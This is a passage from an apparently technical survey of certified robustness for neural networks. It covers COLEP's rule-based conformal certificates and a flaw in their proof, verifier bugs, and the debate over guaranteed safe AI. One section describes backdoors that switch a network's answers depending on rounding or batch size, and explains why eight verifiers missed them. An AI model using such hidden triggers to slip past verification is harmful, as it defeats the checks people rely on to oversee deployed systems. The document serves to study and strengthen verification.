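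COLEP spreads its rules over several circuits. For traffic signs, one circuit has rules about shape, another about border color and a third about content. COLEP then averages their outputs, giving more weight to circuits that are right more often. This averaging limits how much the rules can correct the main model. Suppose the main model gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9 and the shape, color and content detectors all contradict it completely. Each circuit lowers the probability to 0.67, so the average is also 0.67, whereas a single circuit with all three rules would lower it to 0.09.

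### From an altered image to a prediction set

COLEP's certification has three steps. The first uses randomized smoothing to bound how far an attack can move each model's average output over noisy copies of the image. In the experiments, the noise level σ is twice the size of the allowed change, so an average of 0.8 could fall as low as 0.63 or rise as high as 0.91.

The second step, Theorem 1, carries these ranges through the circuit. Within one circuit, a statement may appear as a condition or as a consequence, but not both. So "chihuahua implies dog" and "dog implies animal" can't share a circuit, because "dog" would appear in both roles. The restriction fixes the direction in which each model's output affects the sums, so the program can use the correct end of each range without trying every combination.

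Suppose the probability of a stop sign lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and the probability of an octagon between 0 and 0.2. The corrected probability is lowest at 0.7 and 0, which gives 0.34, and highest at 0.9 and 0.2, which gives 0.77.

The third step builds the prediction set. For each class, COLEP asks a yes-or-no question such as "is this a stop sign?" and calibrates a threshold on held-out images. Theorem 2 uses worst-case scores for this calibration. If a held-out stop sign has a corrected probability between 0.80 and 0.95, its score is based on 0.80. For an image of another sign, the score is based on the highest corrected probability that it is a stop sign. An attack on a new image can't make its score worse than the worst-case score of its clean version, so by the theorem, the prediction set contains the true class at the target rate even under attack.

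Theorem 3 applies to a system that keeps its ordinary threshold. The certified coverage is the share of held-out images whose worst-case score would still pass, taken from the class where that share is lowest. If 82% pass in that class, the certified coverage is 82% before a correction for the limited number of held-out images. With 1,000 images, the correction subtracts about 2.6 points.

### Where the bounds are loose

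The upper limit of 0.77 assumes that one altered image can push both models to their highest values, but each model may reach its maximum under a different change. If the change that raises "stop sign" to 0.9 leaves "octagon" at 0.05, the corrected probability is only 0.70. Smoothing the whole system, as CARE does, accounts for this, while bounding the models separately does not.

A second source of error appears when classes share an attribute. Theorem 1 separately bounds the total weight with the class and the total weight without it, so one model can have two different values in the same calculation. Yang and colleagues reduce this problem with multipliers, which COLEP doesn't use.

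Suppose a no-entry sign and a no-vehicles sign both imply a circle, with a weight of 1.5 for each rule. The probability is at most 0.7 for a no-entry sign, between 0 and 0.5 for a no-vehicles sign, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for a circle. The highest corrected probability of a no-entry sign that these ranges allow is 0.68, but Theorem 1's formula gives 0.74. This bound is looser than the 0.7 we would have without any rules, even though these rules can only lower the probability of a no-entry sign.

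### A gap in the coverage proof

The proofs of Theorems 2 and 3 share a faulty step. With a 90% target, calibration ensures that the yes-or-no answer for each class is right for at least 90% of images. Kang and colleagues conclude that the final set contains the true class at least 90% of the time, but this doesn't follow.

Suppose there are 12 equally common signs. A system that always outputs "not a stop sign" is right for 92% of images. If it rejects every sign in this way, it meets all 12 yes-or-no guarantees, but its prediction set is always empty. Under the calibration rule as printed, a model that gives every sign a probability of 1% on every image passes calibration, even though its prediction set never includes the true class.

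Calibrating each class only on held-out images of that class would fix the proof. AwA2 would then have about 20 calibration images per class, which is enough for a 90% target but too few for a stable threshold. If the experiments used the rule as printed, the reported certified coverage is not a guarantee.

Two smaller problems are easier to fix. Kang and colleagues use the calibration images to set each circuit's weight, but conformal prediction requires them to fix the scoring method without looking at those images. A separate set of images would solve this. Their allowance for sampling error covers only one model, but the bounds on all the circuit's models must hold at once. A stricter error rate for each model would fix this, and with 100,000 noisy copies per image, it would widen the ranges only slightly.

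### COLEP in tests

Kang and colleagues compared COLEP with RSCP, the earlier method that smooths conformal scores without using rules. The tests used 28 rules for traffic signs (GTSRB), 30 for CIFAR-10 and 187 for AwA2. COLEP had higher certified coverage on all three data sets at L2 radii of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and the difference was large at 0.5.

The table shows results under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, at radius 0.25 and with a coverage target of 90%.

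| Data set | RSCP coverage | RSCP average set | COLEP coverage | COLEP average set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 96.8% | 2.36 labels | 97.0% | 2.13 labels |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 3.56 labels | 92.3% | 2.55 labels |
| AwA2 | 92.3% | 5.98 labels | 95.2% | 4.57 labels |

COLEP's sets are smaller and contain the true class slightly more often. Coverage stayed above 90% in all these tests, so the gap in the proof caused no visible failure. The GTSRB figures for AutoAttack match those for a simpler attack in another table to the last digit, which is surprising and may be a copying error.

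On GTSRB, color rules raised certified coverage more than shape rules did. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the accuracy of the detectors, since color is easier to recognize than shape. On CIFAR-10, the most useful rules were about whether an object belongs in the sky, in the water or on the ground. Kang and colleagues don't compare their method with the reshaped scores of Yan and colleagues, which also make RSCP's sets smaller and need no rules.

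### When rules should beat a single model

Kang and colleagues also try to prove that COLEP probably has better coverage than the main model alone. They assume that the main model is right more than half the time on clean images and less than half the time on attacked ones. They also assume that the knowledge models and rules help in both cases. These help more when the detectors are accurate and the attributes distinguish between classes; the octagon rule, for example, would be useless if every sign were an octagon.

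The guarantee is weak for data sets of ordinary size. Suppose the main model is right on 90% of clean images and 20% of attacked ones, and the rules move the probabilities toward the truth by 0.1 on average. With 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, the theorem's lower limit on the probability that COLEP does better is below zero. The limit reaches 95% only with about 3,500 of each.

A separate theorem makes a similar claim about accuracy, but its proof treats an improvement in the average probability of the right answer as an improvement on individual images. Suppose the rules raise that probability from 0.80 to 0.95 on nine images and lower it from 0.55 to 0.45 on a tenth. The average rises, but accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. The main evidence that rules help is therefore experimental.

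### Verifying networks and rules together

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, certify similar neuro-symbolic systems (neural networks combined with logical rules) without random noise. They join the networks and the circuit into one graph, then use an existing verifier to compute bounds for the whole graph.

They argue that finding exact bounds is NP^#P-hard. A circuit's output is linear in each input when the others stay fixed, so its highest and lowest values occur where every input is at one end of its range. With n inputs, there may be 2ⁿ combinations of endpoints to check, and each requires a #P-hard count. Building the circuit in advance does the hard counting once, but the search over combinations remains. The argument describes the work a direct search would need and isn't a formal reduction from a problem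 already known to be that hard.

Manginas and colleagues avoid the search by using interval bounds throughout. They tested how much precision this loses on a task that adds several handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.001. The table shows the share of sums that they certified as correct. Both columns use intervals to bound the network that reads the digits.

| Digits | Exact bounds through the circuit | Intervals through the circuit |
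|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.17% | 86.11% |
| 4 | 81.33% | 81.21% |
| 5 | 78.31% | 76.67% |

The loss is small, but it grows as the circuit gets larger. With pixel changes of up to 0.01, the exact method didn't finish any five-digit sums in 72 hours, while the interval method completed every test within that time.

Another experiment tested two networks on 3,143 frames of dashcam video. One network detects red lights and cars ahead, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule requires braking if there is a red light or a car in front. If the networks give "red light" a probability of 0.6, "car in front" 0.8 and "brake" 0.7, the probability that the system obeys the rule is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.724. A frame counts as robust if this probability stays above 0.5 for every allowed change.

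For pixel changes of up to 0.0001, 82.6% of the test frames were robust. That fell to 6.2% at 0.0005 and to zero at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest possible change to a photograph stored in the ordinary 256-step format is about 0.004, so these certificates cover no altered photograph in that format. Manginas and colleagues expect tighter bounds and certified training to extend the certificates to much larger changes.

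The certified property is also weaker than safe driving because it only requires the two networks' outputs to be consistent with each other. If the first network misses a red light and the second accelerates, the car runs the light even though the outputs satisfy the rule.

### Rules that are wrong or uncertain

A wrong rule can turn a correct answer into a mistake. One of Kang and colleagues' examples for GTSRB is "speed-limit sign implies square", but German speed-limit signs are round. If the main model gives the correct label for a speed-limit sign a probability of 0.9 and the square detector correctly outputs 0, the rule lowers that probability to 0.67. A starting probability of 0.8 would fall to 0.47.

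A wrong rule doesn't necessarily invalidate a certificate. CARE's certificate still shows that the label won't change, although the label may be wrong. Conformal coverage holds for any classifier, so if the calibration data is properly separated, a rule that was already wrong during calibration would make the prediction sets larger without lowering coverage. Changing a rule after calibration is more dangerous because the old threshold no longer fits the new scores.

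Kang and colleagues reply that the rules are part of the model, and that their adversary can alter inputs but not the model. To catch honest mistakes in the rules, they recommend checking them before deployment, possibly with a language model or with existing tools that look for errors in knowledge graphs. They would also give less weight to a rule that holds only 70% of the time. This is consistent with their threat model, but the proof does not cover the checking. They also suggest taking rules from public knowledge sources, some of which an attacker may be able to edit.

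Credal circuits can include some of this uncertainty in the calculation. In an ordinary circuit, the weights of a sum node are fixed numbers. *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks* (2019) describes circuits in which each sum node's weights can vary within a set, and the program finds the highest and lowest value at each node. For example, if a node takes a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.2, and the first input's weight can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the result lies between 0.41 and 0.55.

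These calculations are not always exact. *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2020) presents a method for three tasks on a related type of circuit. The method is always exact for one task. For the other two, its range may be too wide when different paths through the circuit meet again, but a fast test shows whether the range is exact. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (2022) applies circuits to Bayesian networks with uncertain probabilities.

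The same reasoning could bound the effect of limited tampering with COLEP's rules. If the weight of the stop-sign rule could be anywhere from 1 to 2, the corrected probability in the first example would lie between 0.55 and 0.77. Allowing any weight from 0 to 1.5 would cover an attacker who weakens or deletes the rule, but not one who adds a new rule, and the probability would lie between 0.67 and 0.9.

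## Attack tests and the ways certificates fail

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. But the networks with the highest certified accuracy are not the ones that best withstand attacks, and the record for certified accuracy is far below the record for accuracy under attack.

The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 is still SortNet's 40.39%, from 2022. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) omits this budget from its comparison of recent gains because Lipschitz-based methods lead there so clearly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 adversarially trained networks published between 2018 and 2024. The best of them classifies 75.28% of images correctly under AutoAttack. It uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after training.

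### Loose proofs and real weakness

The two figures belong to different networks, so the 35-point gap doesn't measure how loose the proofs are. Melis and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because their adversarially trained teacher and their AD-CERT student share a seven-layer architecture. The table gives their results at 8/255, in percent.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
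|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| Student | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

The student's low score is almost entirely due to real weakness, because only 0.85% of images are undecided. On another 63%, it either misclassifies the image before any attack or has a known attack against it. For the teacher, attacks fail on 42% of images, but the verifier proved robustness on none of the ten images it was run on, so it is unknown how much of that 42% is truly robust.

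The student's certified accuracy is 6.15 points lower than the teacher's accuracy under attack. If the attacks on the teacher are close to the best possible, 5.3 of those points are robustness lost in certified training, and loose proofs account for at most 0.85.

The other 33 points, from the small teacher up to the record, probably come mostly from larger networks and more training data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used 300 million computer-generated images to reach 74%. Verifiers that prove nothing about the small teacher are unlikely to prove anything about networks of that size. So the certified networks really are weaker, and no proof supports the 75%.

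A stronger attack could still lower that figure. A simpler 50-step attack left the MeanSparse network with 78.21% accuracy, and AutoAttack lowered that by another three points. But to bring it down to SortNet's level, a new attack would have to make the network misclassify almost half of the images it now gets right under AutoAttack. SortNet labels only 54.84% of clean images correctly, so the MeanSparse network does better under the strongest attack tried than SortNet does with no attack. Anyone who doesn't need a proof would probably choose the MeanSparse network.

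Attack results have misled people before, as the defences broken in 2018 showed. Similarly, researchers found in 2025 that adaptive attacks, which are designed around how a particular defence works, defeated many published defences for language models.

### Rounding errors

Proofs can also mislead, because most certificates are theorems about real numbers, while computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. So 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes out as 0, while 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 1.

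The simplest failure happens at the edge of the certified region. A program that computes a linear classifier's certified radius rounds at each step. If rounding makes the radius slightly too large, the certificate wrongly covers a thin shell of inputs beyond the true radius.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes an attack that searches for rounding errors and finds adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images. An independent attack in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) also exploits rounding, but its adversarial examples lie outside the certified radius of the original image. The 2022 paper proposes computing the radius with interval arithmetic that accounts for rounding, which gives a range containing the true radius. The program can then use the lower end of that range.

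That corrects the certifier's arithmetic, but the network's arithmetic also rounds. A rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, because two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still produce outputs a fixed distance apart. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents the first Lipschitz-based check that is sound for the rounded computation. The check uses the exact network's constant L and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs at x and at every input within ε of x.

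A simplified version shows what this costs. Suppose rounding moves each score by at most η. The computed gap M at x may be 2η too large, and the computed gap at x′ may be 2η too small, so the label is safe if

M > √2·Lε + 4η.

In the earlier example with M = 0.7 and L = 1, an η of 0.001 reduces the certified radius from 0.495 to 0.492. A certificate can therefore account for ordinary rounding error with little loss of radius, provided someone can prove that η is small.

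### Backdoors triggered by the computer

Rounding is more dangerous when the attacker supplies the network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built backdoors triggered by the computer running the network instead of by the input. They gave a handwritten-digit classifier an extra neuron that computes a sum like the ones above. Depending on the result, the network either works normally, with 98.11% accuracy, or switches its answers, which reduces accuracy to 0.11%.

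The trigger can be a setting as ordinary as batch size. One of these networks, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, had an accuracy of 0.11% when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten, because the larger batch changed the order of the additions.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the networks with 100 test images. All ten configurations detected the easiest backdoor but missed two others. One depends on the precision of the numbers, and the other on a sum of 512 ones, a huge number and its negative. Added in that order, the sum is 512. If the huge number comes first, every 1 is lost to rounding and the sum is 0. The verifiers' bounds did not cover the second result.

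None of the eight computing environments tested triggered that last backdoor, so it shows a flaw in the guarantee more than a working attack. The precision backdoor did work. Running the verifier with exact arithmetic wouldn't help in either case, because the deployed network would still round.

Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier would need detailed information about the deployment to solve this, and they don't offer one. If the machine always adds in the same order and with the same precision, interval bounds that follow that order are sound. Fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, is another option. These backdoors matter much less to someone who trained the network than to someone who downloaded it.

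### Bugs in verifiers

Verifiers are large programs and contain mistakes. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, an early prototype. These counts include cases where a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample, so many of the errors were not false proofs.

Rounding makes it hard even to count incorrect results. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the incorrect results for one tool, SobolBox, rose from 55 to 437, because near misses by other tools now counted as valid counterexamples against it.

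Allowing a tolerance when checking counterexamples changes the property being tested, which may hold as stated but fail once relaxed. In 2026 the organisers therefore required every counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed inputs. If a counterexample's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.

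Comparing verifiers exposes a false proof only if one of them finds a counterexample. In a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of vision transformers. No other entrant could refute any of them, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *SoundnessBench* by training 26 small networks to misclassify certain chosen inputs by a narrow margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then searched for the planted inputs with AutoAttack and with a second attack that made 1,000 attempts of 5,000 steps each. The benchmark consists of the 206 cases in which both attacks failed. Because each case contains a known misclassified input, a tool that reports a proof of robustness for any of them has a bug.

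α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly verified ten of the false properties when using their usual neuron splitting. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou verified none, although neither could run on the transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug, in a library that both use to compute bounds. It concerned average pooling, a step that slides a window over the image and replaces the values inside with their mean. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and when it didn't, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. The developers fixed this after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Until then, agreement between the two leading verifiers was no independent check on networks of this type. Nobody has established the cause of Marabou's errors, though its developers suspect the connection to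 an outside optimisation program.

Planted counterexamples can reveal a bug but can't show that none remain. A stronger remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Such verifiers exist, but Zhou and colleagues note that each method works only with a particular verifier. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. The checker would also have to describe the network correctly itself, because one that made the same assumption about average pooling would have accepted the false proofs.

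### Valid certificates for wrong answers

Even if the arithmetic is right and the verifier has no bugs, an attacker can make a change larger than the threat model allows, and the altered input may then get its own certificate.

The linear classifier from the beginning shows how. It labels the input (3, 1) "positive" with an L2 radius of 1.6. An attacker who moves the input to (−3, −1) gets a score of −18, so the label becomes "negative" with a radius of 18/5 = 3.6. This certificate is correct, because no change shorter than 3.6 would turn the label back to "positive". The attacker moved the input by 6.3, which is more than the original radius of 1.6, and the wrong label now has a larger certified radius than the right one had.

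*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) tests certified image classifiers with the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that are large in the usual measures but hard for a person to notice. The classifiers mislabel the altered images and still issue certificates with large radii. The paper acknowledges that these certificates remain valid, but they mislead anyone who reads a large radius as a sign that the label is right.

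A certificate for the altered input covers the clean one only if the attacker's change was within the certified radius, and a defender who knows no limit on the size of that change can't tell whether it was. The same problem arises with poisoned training data. Filters for retrieved passages are similarly weak because an attacker can write a passage that violates RAGSentinel's separation assumption.

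Certificates can help an attacker. An attacker who knows the certified radius can start the search beyond it. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that exploits certificates. The attack found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the changes by more than 10%. Smaller changes are harder to detect. Keeping the radii secret won't stop an attacker who has a copy of the model and can compute them.

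### Certificates that cover too much

A certificate can also cover too large a set. If S(x) contains an input whose true label differs from that of x, a certificate for x guarantees that the model misclassifies at least one of the two.

For images with values from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 makes this unavoidable, because a grey image with every value at 0.5 is within reach of every other image. A classifier with correct certificates for both a 3 and a 7 would have to label the grey image as both. Even with a budget of 0.4, an attacker can fade one pen stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw another with a brightness of 0.4, and a person may then read a different digit.

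In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested leading networks, some adversarially trained and some certifiably robust. They made small changes to images that left the networks' labels the same, provably so for the certified networks, but people who labeled the altered images put them in a different class. Certified accuracy counts such cases as successes because it compares the network's label for every altered image with the original label.

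A classifier can also be too insensitive, keeping the same label when a change to the image alters its true class. Tramèr and colleagues found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples, which exploit too much sensitivity, make this problem worse. They trace this to features in standard data sets that predict the label and are too robust. Suppose every ship in a data set has a blue background and no other object does. A classifier that looks only at the background is right on every test image and very hard to fool with small changes, but it would miss a change that turned the ship into something else. Neither its test accuracy nor its certificates would reveal the problem.

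Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that had been altered at 8/255 and had fooled their best network. From the answers, they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, so human accuracy on attacked images would level off near 90%. They project that network accuracy would level off at about the same point as networks and training sets grow.

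So about ten of the 25 points between the 75% record and a perfect score are not worth pursuing, because a network could gain them only by giving wrong answers. Even reaching 90% looks impractical with current methods. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors.

The 10% comes from a small study and may be too low. AutoAttack looks for images that fool a network. An attack that looked for images that change a person's answer would probably find more.

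Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that attacks should be allowed to produce only images that keep their original label. A certificate would need the same restriction on S(x), for example a separate budget for each image. Norm balls are a popular choice for S(x) because they are easy to write down, but no formula exists for where the true label changes, so someone would have to decide that.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

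This difficulty is much greater for AI systems that act in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless argue that developers should build advanced AI around formal guarantees. Like the argument for certificates, their argument is based on the limits of testing, because a highly capable system could do great harm in a situation that nobody tested.

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation.

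An image certificate is a very small example of this. The set S(x) serves as the world model, "the label doesn't change" is the specification, and a program such as α,β-CROWN is the verifier.

The central objection is that real-world harm is hard to specify formally. "The label doesn't change" is easy to state, but it is the wrong requirement when a change to the input also changes the true label. A rule such as "do not harm the patient" is far harder to state formally. Opening a window may be harmless in June and dangerous in January, and whether a drug helps depends on facts about the patient that no one has recorded. Someone has to express all of this mathematically before a verifier can start, and any mistake in the specification carries over to the guarantee.

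Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this. They argue that the world model need not be complete, because the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will be used. Where the model is uncertain, it should if possible overestimate the range of outcomes, so that the guarantee is conservative. Developers can also use several world models and specifications, or a probability distribution over them, instead of relying on one.

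These replies help, but each has a drawback. Overestimating what could happen may leave the verifier unable to approve anything useful, as loose interval bounds can. A probabilistic guarantee still depends on whether the world model is complete. Suppose a verifier proves that, according to the world model, the chance of serious harm is at most one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the overall limit is about 1%, and no improvement in the proof can lower it.

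A more modest reply is that a developer could leave "harm" undefined and prove narrower properties, such as that an agent never sends files outside a company's network, or that a controller keeps an aircraft within its speed limits. Each proof rules out one way of causing harm. This reply is persuasive for systems with few ways to act, but less so for a general assistant, which can do damage with words alone.

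Work from 2025 and 2026 supports both sides. The 2025 verification competition included a benchmark called Cersyve, which is close to a small version of the proposal. It has nine control tasks with two to six state variables each. Every test network includes a controller, the equations of motion, the safety limits and a learned rule that marks some states as safe. The verifier has to show that those states respect the limits and that the system never leaves them once it enters.

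The language for writing specifications has also improved. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's old format could not express properties involving several networks or linear arithmetic constraints. A new version, released in 2026, handles several networks and nonlinear operations, and every benchmark in the regular track adopted it. Users still have to know which properties they want to specify.

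The backdoors that Szász and colleagues built show that verification can fail even for properties that are easy to specify. The verifiers had the right specification but still approved networks that failed on real machines. This happened because the mathematical description left out how the machines add, and a world model for a general system would have to leave out far more.

Scale is a separate obstacle. Cersyve's tasks have at most six state variables, and verifiers can't yet handle even GPT-2 as a whole. A faster verifier might eventually remove this obstacle, but it would not supply a world model. A general assistant acts on conversations, markets and institutions, and nobody has equations of motion for those.
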